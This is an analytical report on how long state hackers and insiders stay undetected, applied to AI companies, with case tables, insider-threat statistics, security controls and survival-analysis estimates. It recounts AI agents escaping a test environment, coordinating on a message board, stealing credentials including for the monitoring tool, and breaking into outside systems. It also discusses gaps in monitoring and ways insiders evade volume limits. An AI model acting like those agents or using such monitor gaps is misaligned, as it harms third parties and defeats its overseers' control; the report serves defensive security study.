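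| Storm-0558, in Microsoft's email service | 15 May 2023 or earlier | 15 June 2023 | At least a month | The State Department, a customer | Unusual access to mailboxes |
| Volt Typhoon, in US infrastructure | 2019 or earlier, in some cases | By February 2024 | At least five years, in some cases | US agencies and private companies | Investigations at several victims |
| NXP | Late 2017 | Early 2020 | Just over two years | Fox-IT | Connections seen while investigating an airline |
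| F5 | – | 9 August 2025 | – | F5 | – |

In four of the seven cases, at the medical institution, SolarWinds, Microsoft and NXP, somebody outside the organisation noticed the intrusion first. This happened to SolarWinds and Microsoft even though they are technology companies with far more security staff than most victims. Both learned of their intrusions because the hackers had used them to reach other targets, and two of those targets detected the hackers by monitoring their own systems: FireEye in the SolarWinds case and the State Department in the Microsoft case.

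By breaking into about 100 of SolarWinds' customers, the hackers gave about 100 security teams a chance to notice them, and discovery still took until December. A state that only wanted an AI company's weights would have no reason to touch its customers, so the company would have to notice the theft itself or hope that an intelligence service or a security firm came across it. Tampering with a model that the company later sells is a little more like SolarWinds, since customers might notice the model behaving oddly, but they would have to recognise that as more than an ordinary fault.

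A new phone and an unusual pattern of mailbox access are small clues that usually have innocent explanations. Fox-IT was not working for NXP when it saw the connections. FireEye and the State Department each had a record of the event and a person with time to ask about it. The State Department's analysts classed their alert as moderate, and a company that collects every log but investigates only its most serious alerts might well have missed both clues.

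None of these clues came from the original break-in. Google never worked out how hackers got into the server, SolarWinds never worked out how hackers got into the network, and Microsoft never worked out how hackers obtained the key. Mandiant had the same difficulty in most of its BRICKSTORM cases. Expired logs are one reason for these gaps.

In every case except perhaps F5's, the hackers relied on genuine logins or, in Storm-0558's case, forged tokens that worked as well as genuine ones. They also often used machines that the victim did not watch closely. BRICKSTORM sat on appliances, Volt Typhoon entered through edge devices, and UNC6508 spent its first year on a survey server. Microsoft's 2021 intrusion began on the device of an employee who had recently joined through an acquisition. Together, these habits evade much ordinary monitoring, which looks for malware on ordinary computers. Several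 of the groups were also active only for short periods, weeks apart in NXP's case, so on most days there was no activity to detect.

### Why famous cases are a poor guide to typical ones

Cases often become famous because they lasted a long time, affected many people or embarrassed somebody important. An intrusion caught on its second day would not get a months-long government review. Five of the six cases with a known length lasted longer than Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage, so averaging the lengths in the table would overstate how long states usually stay hidden before being caught. The average could still understate how long they stay hidden overall, because the table, like the median, omits undiscovered intrusions.

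A list of long intrusions also cannot show what made them long. Nearly all of them involved stolen credentials, but criminals who are caught within a week use stolen credentials too. To learn whether stolen credentials prolong an intrusion, investigators would have to compare long and short intrusions by similar groups, and the short ones are rarely reported publicly. The evidence that unmonitored appliances prolong intrusions is better, because monitoring software cannot raise an alert about a machine it does not run on. But nobody has published how many BRICKSTORM intrusions were cut short because an appliance was well monitored.

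The cases are also less independent than they look. When FireEye published its findings on 13 December 2020, it gave every other victim the means to discover its own intrusion at once. Roughly 100 intrusions were discovered essentially because of one alert about one phone, and all of them would have lasted longer if FireEye had dismissed it. BRICKSTORM's 393-day figure has the same problem to some degree. Once Mandiant knew what to look for, it could find intrusions that had begun at very different times, so their lengths depend partly on when the search started, not just on how well each victim monitored its systems.

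NXP learned of its breach through the same kind of luck, because Chimera had also attacked an airline that called in the right investigators. If a state broke into only one AI company, with malware and internet addresses it used nowhere else, investigators would have no other victim to start from.

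## What incidents at AI companies show about detection

AI companies have disclosed several of their own security incidents, none of them a confirmed state operation. The six in the table involve a lone hacker, contractors, security researchers, an employee and the companies' own AI agents (models that can take actions on computers by themselves).

| Incident | Time before the company noticed | Who noticed | From noticing to public disclosure |
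|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker in OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | Not public | Not public | About 15 months |
| Contractors using Anthropic models without permission, 2026 | Several weeks | An outsider | Three weeks at most |
| OpenAI's agents in its research systems, 2026 | 11 days after they last escaped, 90 after the first sign | OpenAI | Two days |
| Anthropic's agents breaking into outside systems, 2026 | About seven months in one case | Anthropic, searching old records | Nine days at most for the first three cases |
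| Hacktron's test of OpenAI, July 2026 | Not public | Apparently Hacktron | About eight weeks at most |
| A listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, September 2026 | A few days | OpenAI | 13 days |

### A hacker, contractors, testers and an employee

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed new technology, and took details of the company's AI designs. OpenAI told its staff and board that April. Digital Trends reported that the company did not tell the public or the FBI because nobody had stolen user or partner data and the hacker seemed to be a private individual with no foreign ties. *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024) reports that the public learned of the intrusion in July 2024, after two people spoke anonymously to the New York Times.

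The hacker did not reach the systems that held the models' code. But a forum like this is a likely place to find the research secrets that make long-term access worthwhile. OpenAI's view that no state was involved is hard to check, because the company did not ask the FBI to investigate.

In April 2026, after a tip from an outsider, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at companies that label its data were using models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a small group of partners. According to The Next Web, the contractors' access route had been open for several weeks, and they could have reached Mythos Preview for about two weeks of that time. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

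Those 90 minutes show that Anthropic could respond quickly once somebody had told it where to look, but not how long its own monitoring would have taken to find the contractors. The access ran through a vendor's systems, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary. Anthropic may have been less able to monitor those systems than its own. The contractors could use the models but did not get the weights, so the case does not show whether Anthropic would notice a large file leaving its network.

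News of the access came out quickly. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported that by 22 April Anthropic was telling the press it was investigating. Anthropic gave a fuller account in August.

Anthropic found a longer-lasting problem on the same platforms, where its filters against biological weapons had not been running on contractors' conversations for eleven months. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the log of what they would have caught. This was a mistake rather than an intrusion, but it matters for detection because an empty log looks much the same whether the monitor has stopped recording or had nothing to record. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it did not know about.

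Hacktron, a security company, tested OpenAI's defences in July 2026. Three of its researchers, using Anthropic's Claude, took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached an internal code repository in under 72 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). They proposed a harmless change to the code as proof, reported the flaws to OpenAI and stopped. Hacktron said OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report.

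OpenAI apparently learned of the access from Hacktron. Its monitoring might have detected the researchers if they had stayed longer, but a thief could have copied a good deal of code in the time they had. The test began on 23 July, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), two days after OpenAI admitted that its own agents had attacked another company. OpenAI's security staff were presumably on high alert that week, though they may also have been too busy to notice much else.

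OpenAI did better with the listening device, which it found in a meeting room on 30 September 2026. The company said an employee had planted it a few days earlier. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed the employee checking the spot where the device had been. Police arrested him on 9 October, and the case became public four days later. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed him near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. That footage seems to have become useful only after OpenAI found the device.

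The criminal complaint does not explain why the employee wanted the recordings. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Somebody can come across a hidden recorder because it is a physical object, unlike a copied file.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The intruders in the best-documented incident were AI agents. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, and ran them as agents in a research environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. At OpenAI's request, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI,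 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The agents did many of the things a human intruder would do, such as stealing credentials and giving themselves administrator rights. The dates OpenAI published in August therefore give some idea of how quickly a leading AI company notices unauthorised activity in its own research systems.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
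|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first unexpected file to a shared server | – |
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents | – |
| 26 May | Used the server to reach the internet | One team saw some of this at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrators' rights on the server | An alert went off, and staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found the compromise and took the server offline |
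| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | – |
| 19 July | Gained wide access to OpenAI's research cloud | An alert went off, and staff began stopping the test |
| 20 July | – | Staff connected the agents with Hugging Face |

OpenAI's tools raised an alert within a day of the agents becoming administrators. The staff on duty traced the activity to the right test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. When the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance. Nobody acted fully on the information the company already had until another two weeks had passed and a second break-out had occurred.

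This makes the dwell time hard to state. It is one day if measured from when the agents first gained administrator rights to the first alert, but 90 days if measured from the first unexpected file to the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the test. The longer figure seems more useful for a company trying to protect its weights, because an alert does not interrupt a theft unless someone acts on it.

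OpenAI's own monitoring did not reveal the break-in at Hugging Face until a week after it ended. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials the agents had collected, and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them in response to the attack.

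Even the last response left the agents about five and a half hours. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. That response time is slow against intruders that work as fast as software does, though it would be excellent by the standards of Mandiant's cases.

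The agents were easier to catch than spies in some ways, because they acted conspicuously, crashed a server and left written records of their reasoning. A careful state group would try to avoid all of that. But the agents were also harder to catch in other ways. They had been assigned to hack, so suspicious activity had an innocent explanation, and OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards it uses on public products. It has since tightened its monitoring. I expect skilled spies would have gone undetected for longer in the same environment, but one incident is too little evidence to be sure.

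In October 2026 METR reported that it had found gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents.

### Seven months in Anthropic's own files

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. This happened because somebody had mistakenly left a test connected to the internet. Anthropic announced the incidents on 30 July.

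The search had missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic came across in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Unlike in several of the state intrusions, where logs had expired, a complete record of this intrusion had existed for about seven months. Nobody had read it, and Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts.

In another Anthropic case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on sensitive machines, outside the company's monitoring, and the agent started other agents. Staff found out only because one of these deleted a large number of other computing jobs, according to rud.is. Anthropic thinks the deletion was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm it. If the agent had copied files instead of deleting jobs, staff might not have noticed.

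### Why the lack of a known theft is weak evidence

As of early December 2026, no company or government has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. In the nearest proven case, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). States may still have tried, and Anthropic has told investors that people using false identities apply for its jobs (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

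How reassuring this is depends on whether the public would know about a theft if one had happened. Suppose, purely for illustration, that before considering the lack of a known case you put the chance of a theft at 30%. Call the chance that a theft would be public by now *q*. The chance of a theft, given that none is known, is then:

0.3 × (1 − *q*) / [0.3 × (1 − *q*) + 0.7]

If *q*, the chance that a theft would become public, is 90%, the silence lowers the chance of a theft from 30% to about 4%, so it is strong evidence against one. But a theft becomes public only if somebody notices the intrusion, investigators work out that the intruder took weights, and somebody tells the public. If each step has a 60% chance given the one before, *q* is only about 22%, and the chance of a theft falls only from 30% to about 25%.

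The third step may be the most likely of the three. OpenAI did not publicly disclose the 2023 intrusion, but people told a newspaper about it, and the theft of a leading model's weights would be a much bigger story. However, OpenAI had told its employees about the intrusion, and a company that suspected a state would probably tell far fewer people. The government might also ask the company to say nothing, as the US Justice Department asked F5 to do for a while.

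The first two steps look weaker. An outsider exposed the contractors, Hacktron apparently had to tell OpenAI about its own test, and Anthropic searched its transcripts because of bad news from another company. If logs have expired, investigators may also be unable to tell what an intruder took.

The lack of reported thefts in recent months is especially weak evidence that none occurred. BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted more than a year on average, so a theft in autumn 2026 could easily still be undiscovered. A lack of reported thefts from 2023 should count for more, but only if someone has gone back to look and the records still exist.

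None of this is evidence of a theft. It means that any estimate of the likelihood of theft has to rest mostly on other factors, such as how much states want the weights and how well companies protect them. According to rud.is, Anthropic conceded in August that no frontier developer, including itself, was yet protected against the most sophisticated state attackers.

The lack of reported incidents would be more informative if companies tested their detection better. A company could hire people to try to copy a dummy weight file without warning its security staff, then publish how many attempts the staff caught and how quickly. Hacktron's test came closest to this, but it went no further than source code and covered only one route into one company.

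Thorough searches of old records would help too. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Because the known incidents served as a check on the search, this is better evidence than a company reporting no signs of trouble. But with only four known incidents, a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and unknown incidents may be harder to find than those four were. The transcripts also record what AI models did, so a human intruder might not appear in them.

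Outsiders would also need to know what a company had searched. The office of US Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period and models its first search covered, or whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The discovery of the fourth showed that they were not. Similarly, OpenAI's statement of "no indications" after it found the listening device would be much more informative if OpenAI also said which logs its staff had checked, how far back they went, and whether they would have shown a copy of the weights leaving the network.

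## Insiders: how long they go unnoticed and what catches them

The state hackers in the earlier cases put much of their effort into getting genuine logins. An insider has one from the first day, so there is no break-in to detect, and the early steps of a theft can look like ordinary work. Most of the data on how long insiders go unnoticed comes from cases of government spies and of employees who stole money. Cases of stolen company secrets are fewer and less well dated.

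### American spies

PERSEREC, a research centre in the US Defense Department, keeps a database of Americans who spied or tried to. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) analysed the 209 known cases from that period and grouped them by when each person began.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
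| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Active for less than a year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Active for 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Active for 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Of the 67 who began since 1990, 48 passed information. Fourteen of those 48 were active for less than a year and 12 for five years or more, so the median is between one and five years. Mandiant's median for espionage intrusions is much shorter, at 122 days.

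These figures leave out spies who have never been caught, and Herbig has no doubt that there are some. They also make recent spies look easier to catch than they are. Herbig calls the fall in long careers, from 37% to 18%, heartening, but nobody who began after 2010 could have reached five years by 2015, whereas people who began before 1980 had at least 35 years to be caught.

The 28% caught before passing anything probably includes many amateurs. Most of the recent group were volunteers. Their most common first step was to contact a foreign embassy, and the FBI reportedly watches the embassies most likely to be interested. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the group, who therefore did not need to contact an embassy.

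Brief spying can also go unnoticed for years. Hassan Abujihaad, a US Navy signalman, sent a jihadist website classified plans for his battle group's voyage in spring 2001. He left the Navy with an honourable discharge in 2002. Investigators arrested him in 2007, after a raid on the website founder's home turned up the plans and a former roommate informed on him.

### Employees who stole money or secrets

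Studies of fraud offer larger samples. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by ACFE, an association of professional fraud investigators, covers 2,402 cases of employees defrauding their employers. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026).

CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, found a much longer delay. In *Insider Threat Study*, Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) used Secret Service files to examine 67 insiders, mostly in American finance. In the 47 cases with usable dates, an average of 32 months passed before the victim detected the fraud. This is an average rather than a median, and the Secret Service may see more serious frauds than most investigators do. Managers' frauds lasted an average of 33 months, compared with 18 months for other employees. Cummings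 and colleagues attributed the difference to managers' better access to information and looser supervision.

Fraud is an imperfect guide to espionage because stolen money goes missing from somebody's accounts, whereas copying a file removes nothing. One accountant in the CERT study paid a fictitious employee for six years, until her supervisor, who was preparing to buy a house, found cash missing.

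*Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) is the CERT study closest in subject to the theft of AI secrets. It collects 29 cases of insiders stealing American companies' secrets for a foreign company or government. It does not give a typical duration, but in one case a senior research engineer sold trade secrets to a foreign company for more than five years. His employer found out when it interviewed a job applicant who had worked for the buyer.

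### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. Most of the dates below come from the trial evidence summarised in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account |
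| June 2022 | He is in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up |
| Early 2023 | He is founding his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive |
| April 2023 | The uploads described at trial end |
| December 2023 | He downloads the files to his own computer and resigns less than two weeks later |
| March 2024 | Prosecutors obtain an indictment |
| 29 January 2026 | A jury convicts him |

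The jury took three hours to find the former Google worker guilty on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

The Justice Department's summary omits when Google discovered the uploads and what alerted it. Ding still had his job in December 2023, so Google had probably not yet realised what he had taken. He was indicted three months later. The theft therefore seems to have gone unnoticed for roughly 19 to 22 months.

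Ding took more than 2,000 pages about the chips, networking equipment and software in Google's AI data centres. That averages about six pages a day over the eleven months of uploads, a volume that would be hard to distinguish from an engineer's normal reading. Some of the clearest warning signs were outside Google's network. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai.

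### False applicants and vetting

Some insiders are impostors from the start. North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities. The worker usually lives outside the employer's country, often in China or Russia. A paid helper in the employer's country receives the company laptop and keeps it running at home, so the worker appears to log in from there. Most of the salary goes to the North Korean government. Some workers have also stolen data and demanded money for its return. In Mandiant's cases, such workers typically stayed hidden for as long as spies did.

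In the filing for its November 2026 share sale, Anthropic warned investors that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. According to Constantin, Anthropic also warned in the filing of state-backed groups and competitors pressuring people after they join. The warning about false identities concerns applicants, so it is not evidence that Anthropic hired any of them.

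Vetting is meant to stop such people before they get any access. Anthropic asks recruits for a government-issued identification number to verify their identity and right to work. An impostor using a stolen identity may have a valid number, so it also helps to meet new staff and give them their laptops in person.

Genuine applicants who become disloyal later are harder to screen out. The fraudsters in the CERT study had worked for their employer for more than five years on average before they began. Ding began after about three years, and half of the spies who started since 1990 were 40 or older at the time. A background check at hiring would have found little in many of these cases. Even past offenders can have clean records. According to ASIS's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks*, employers referred only 54% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 study to the police or other authorities. Cummings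 and colleagues recommend repeating some checks during employment and looking for unexplained wealth. Looking for unexplained wealth might reveal a bribe, but not a threat against an employee's family.

Collections of insider cases include only people who passed vetting. They cannot show how many people vetting turned away, so its benefit is largely unmeasured.

### Limiting what one person can do

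Under least access, employees can reach only what their current work requires, which limits in advance what an insider could steal. In 18 of the 23 cases where Collins and colleagues knew what the insider's job covered, the insider took material from outside it. Tighter permissions might have prevented some of those thefts. But 11 of the 21 insiders whose computer access was known had permission to use the material they stole. Others had no account and got in by bribing colleagues, stealing their passwords or tricking them. An insider with tight permissions can use the same methods on colleagues with wider access.

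Two-person approval acts at the moment of access, and Anthropic already requires a second employee to approve requests for access to Claude's weights. The evidence for this control is indirect and comes from how rarely insiders work together. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 insiders, of whom 11.5% colluded with another insider and 21.3% with an outsider. Cummings and colleagues found only one case of collusion between insiders. But CERT told the House Financial Services Committee in 2011 that a third of malicious insiders in finance recruited others. These figures come from the same research group, so the rate must depend heavily on which cases the group counts.

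The rate would probably also rise if companies required two people for every sensitive action, because most of these insiders could act alone and didn't need a partner. A second approver would then give more protection if picked at random than if chosen by the thief. Suppose one employee in 200 would help with a theft (an invented figure). A randomly picked approver would be willing to help 0.5% of the time. A thief who could choose among 20 approvers, and somehow knew whom to ask, would have a nearly 10% chance of finding at least one willing to help (1 − (199/200)^20).

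An approver can also help a thief unintentionally. Some managers in the CERT fraud cases manipulated their subordinates, so subordinates should not approve their managers' requests. The approval rule also needs to cover requests by AI agents, since agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic have acted without permission. A state could bribe or threaten both the requester and the approver, but this would take more work, and either person might report the approach.

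Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody can both do harm and hide it. An engineer who can read the weights should not be able to edit the log of who read them, and whoever prepares a training dataset should not have the final say on using it. This control mostly helps after the harmful act, by leaving a record that the insider cannot change. Of the 29 insiders studied by Collins and colleagues, 27 tried to hide what they did, for example by deleting files or using a colleague's login. The accountant with the fictitious employee had sole responsibility for the accounts she was stealing from. But if the engineer and the keeper of the log collude, they can defeat the separation completely.

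### Monitoring, leave and exit checks

Monitoring for bulk access can catch a theft in progress. Software compares how much each person reads or copies with what is normal for them or for others in the same job. Automated detection has a poor record against fraud. In the CERT study, auditing caught 41% of the cases and software was known to have helped in only 6%, though the study is from 2012 and tools have improved. More recent ACFE data, reported in Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, links active data monitoring to 53% lower median losses, though companies that monitor their data closely may also be better run in other ways.

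Patient insiders are especially hard to catch by the volume they take. The CERT frauds that lasted 32 months or more typically involved dozens of small thefts. Unusual hours are not a reliable sign either. In the foreign-beneficiary cases, 14 of the 20 insiders whose hours were known stole only during working hours. Two colluding insiders could each copy half of what they wanted and stay below a per-person limit. A company can make this harder by also tracking the total taken from each store of files, whoever took it.

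During compulsory leave, a colleague takes over an employee's work for a week or two and may notice something wrong. According to the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), frauds by people who refused to take holidays had a median loss of $250,000, compared with $104,000 for all cases. Employers that use job rotation and compulsory holidays have 49% lower median losses than those that don't. Neither figure measures how long the fraud lasted. Leave works best against schemes that need constant attention, such as hiding a gap in the books or repeatedly altering training data. It would do little against an engineer who copied a checkpoint once. It may also reveal nothing if the stand-in is an accomplice or the person on leave can still log in remotely.

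Exit checks look back over a departing employee's activity. They have more direct evidence behind them than most of these controls. Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, measured the time between each insider's last known theft and their departure. They had usable dates for 26 cases and fitted a simple model, in which the share of last thefts that fall within the final *d* days of employment is:

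1 − (1 − 0.0205)^*d*

This gives about 70% for 60 days. The fit was poor, as they acknowledge, and the sample was small. A reviewer also might not recognise a theft within the 60 days, since many employees legitimately open a lot of files while handing over their work.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem for judging the risk from spies. Moore and colleagues included only insiders who left before anyone discovered the theft. That would exclude spies whose value lies in staying employed, as well as anyone caught while still at work. The study also assumes that the insider has not yet passed the material on, and most of these checks come too late if they have.

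The uploads described at Ding's trial stopped about eight months before he resigned, so a review of his last 60 days would have missed them. A longer review could have found them if Google still had the logs. A foreign state could tell its insider to stop copying well before resigning, or not to resign at all.

### Reports from colleagues

Fraud investigators have consistently found tips the most useful means of detection. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's latest study. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips revealed almost three times as many frauds as internal audits, and that 55% of tips came from employees. Employees' tips therefore exposed about a quarter of the frauds.

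ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022), which covered 2,110 cases, found that frauds lasted 12 months at organisations with a reporting hotline and 18 months at those without one. Hotlines may not explain the whole difference, because small firms are less likely to have one (24%, compared with 73% of companies overall) and larger companies also have more auditors. Still, hotlines are one of the few controls whose effect anyone has measured in time rather than money.

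A reporting channel can work at any stage, including before a theft, if an employee reports an offer of money. Collusion may make a report more likely, because each extra accomplice might talk or arouse suspicion. Coercion is harder to deal with, because threatened employees will come forward only if they expect the company to protect them, and perhaps their relatives, rather than just dismiss them. They also need to be able to report to someone other than their manager, who may be the person applying the pressure.

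Tips will probably be less common in espionage than in fraud. A colleague may notice a dishonest accountant's new car, but an employee whose job involves reading model code can secretly pass it on without behaving differently at work. Customers detected 30% of the CERT frauds, but they would not notice a theft of weights.

### What these controls cost, and who pays

Close monitoring exposes many innocent people to suspicion. In a company with 5,000 employees, five of them thieves, an alert that flags 80% of thieves and 1% of everyone else would flag four thieves and about 50 innocent people. Moore and colleagues list employee privacy among the constraints on exit reviews and warn of false accusations. They recommend making consent to reviews a condition of employment and limiting the closest scrutiny to the weeks around a departure. Consent is weak protection, since refusing means giving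 up the job. Limiting scrutiny is better, but it would leave long-serving spies largely unwatched. For model weights, a company can reduce the conflict between monitoring and privacy by closely watching a few systems that hold the files and leaving most private messages alone.

Monitoring could also deter people who want to expose wrongdoing. Herbig counts leaks to the press as a form of espionage, and a system that records who opened a document will identify a whistleblower as readily as a spy. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI only through anonymous sources. Companies could help by letting staff take safety concerns to an independent body without going through the security team. That would protect some disclosures, though probably not those that journalists obtain from confidential files.

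Restricting access makes research less open, and researchers who cannot see each other's work may repeat mistakes and miss useful ideas. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to Constantin. The harm to research is a stronger argument against closing off research discussions than against locking up weights, because researchers have to discuss their methods to improve them, while few of the many people who use a model need to copy its weights.

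The heaviest burden may fall on foreign-born staff. In 22 of the 29 cases in Collins and colleagues' study, the theft was meant to benefit an organisation or government in the insider's country of birth. This figure doesn't measure the risk posed by foreign-born employees, because Collins and colleagues chose only cases with a foreign beneficiary and did not count the foreign-born employees who stole nothing. In a large company, those employees would far outnumber the thieves.

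Country of birth is a crude way to find spies, even when the threat is theft for a foreign state and relatives abroad give a hostile government a means of pressure. Money was a motive for 28% of the Americans who began spying since 1990 and divided loyalties for 22%, so a security team that concentrated on immigrants would miss many spies. That focus might also discourage the people most exposed to foreign pressure from reporting it. Two-person approval and narrow permissions avoid much of this problem because they apply to everyone. Companies could then offer confidential help to staff with relatives at risk without treating them as suspects.

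## Estimating how long a state could stay hidden in an AI lab

Nobody has published a dwell time for a state intrusion at an AI company, and no theft of weights has been confirmed, so there are no cases to average. An estimate has to start from dwell times reported for other victims and adjust them for how AI companies differ.

### A constant chance of detection

The standard tool is survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to estimate how long patients live. Here, the survival function, S(*t*), is the probability that an intrusion is still undetected *t* days after first access, so it starts at 100% and never rises.

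How quickly it falls depends on the hazard rate, the chance per day that somebody detects an intrusion that has stayed hidden so far. The simplest assumption is that this rate never changes. S(*t*) then halves every time another median passes:

S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/median)

Mandiant's median time to detect espionage intrusions is 122 days. If the chance of detection is the same each day, it is about 0.57% a day, and the chance of staying hidden for a year is 2^(−365/122), or about 13%.

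Yoder and colleagues' figure of 393 days for BRICKSTORM is a mean. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of staying hidden for a year is therefore e^(−365/393), or just under 40%. Treating the 393 days as a median would give 53%.

A third figure comes from a mathematical model of weight theft in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). The paper assumes a 0.1% chance of detection per day, which gives a median of almost two years before detection.

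| Starting figure | Chance of detection per day | Hidden after six months | Hidden after a year | Hidden after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage median of 122 days | 0.57% | 35% | 13% | 2% |
| BRICKSTORM mean of 393 days | 0.25% | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| Brown and colleagues' assumption | 0.10% | 83% | 69% | 48% |

### Why one median misleads

A constant hazard rate fits real incidents badly. The median time to detection across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days. With that median and a constant hazard rate, about one intrusion in 70 million would have lasted a year, but 6% did.

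Ordinary data breaches follow the same pattern. In *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, Xu and Nguyen (2022) collected 2,123 breach notices filed in California between 2012 and 2020. The median time from breach to identification was 20 days. If an unidentified breach had the same chance of being identified each day, that median would imply a mean of 29 days, but the actual mean was 102, and the longest breach went unnoticed for more than eight years. Few of these cases are likely to involve states, and more than a third of the notices lacked one of the two dates, so only the shape of the distribution is useful here.

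*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) examined 150 publicly reported hacking and malware incidents from 2016 or earlier. The mean discovery time was 198 days. If the daily chance of discovering a still-hidden incident had been constant, victims would have discovered 10% of the incidents within 20 days, but they discovered 23%. The paper's figures imply that this chance fell from about 1.3% in the first 20 days to 0.3% over the next 40, then rose to about 0.6%. The rise may be noise, since the sample is small and many victims reported times in whole months.

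The hazard rate can fall in this way even if no single intruder becomes harder to catch. Suppose half of all intrusions are careless, with a median of 30 days, and half are careful, with a median of 400 days. Each group has its own constant hazard rate. For all intrusions together:

S(*t*) = ½ × 2^(−*t*/30) + ½ × 2^(−*t*/400)

The overall median is about 86 days, and about 27% of the intrusions last more than a year. Someone who knew only the median and assumed a constant hazard rate would expect only 5% to last that long.

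In this example, the overall hazard rate drops from 1.2% a day at the start to less than 0.2% after a year, because by then victims have caught nearly all the careless intruders. An intruder who has lasted 86 days has a 46% chance of lasting another year.

The hazard rate can also change within one intrusion, because stealing files is more noticeable than waiting quietly. Suppose a careful intruder from the example waits a year and then spends five days copying files, with a 10% chance of detection on each of those days. The intruder has a 53% chance of getting through the year undetected and a 59% chance (0.9^5) of getting through the copying, so the chance of getting through both is 31%. A hazard rate measured only during the wait would leave out the risk from copying.

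### Counting intrusions that are still running

Survival analysis can account for intrusions that are still hidden. Statisticians call their durations censored, meaning that each is known only to have lasted at least a certain time. *Novelty Detection in Network Traffic* (2023) applies survival analysis to computer networks and treats each observation as either a complete or a censored duration.

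With a constant hazard rate, the correction is simple. The estimated rate is the number of detections divided by the total number of days that all the intrusions stayed hidden, including those still running. Take 100 invented intrusions. Victims detected 60 of them after an average of 176 days, which corresponds to a median of 122. The other 40 have been running for an average of 500 days. The hazard rate is:

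60 / (60 × 176 + 40 × 500) = 0.196% a day

The chance of staying hidden for a year is then 49%. Ignoring the 40 undetected intrusions would give 13%, as in the table above. For real state intrusions, an analyst would have to guess both the number still running and their average length.

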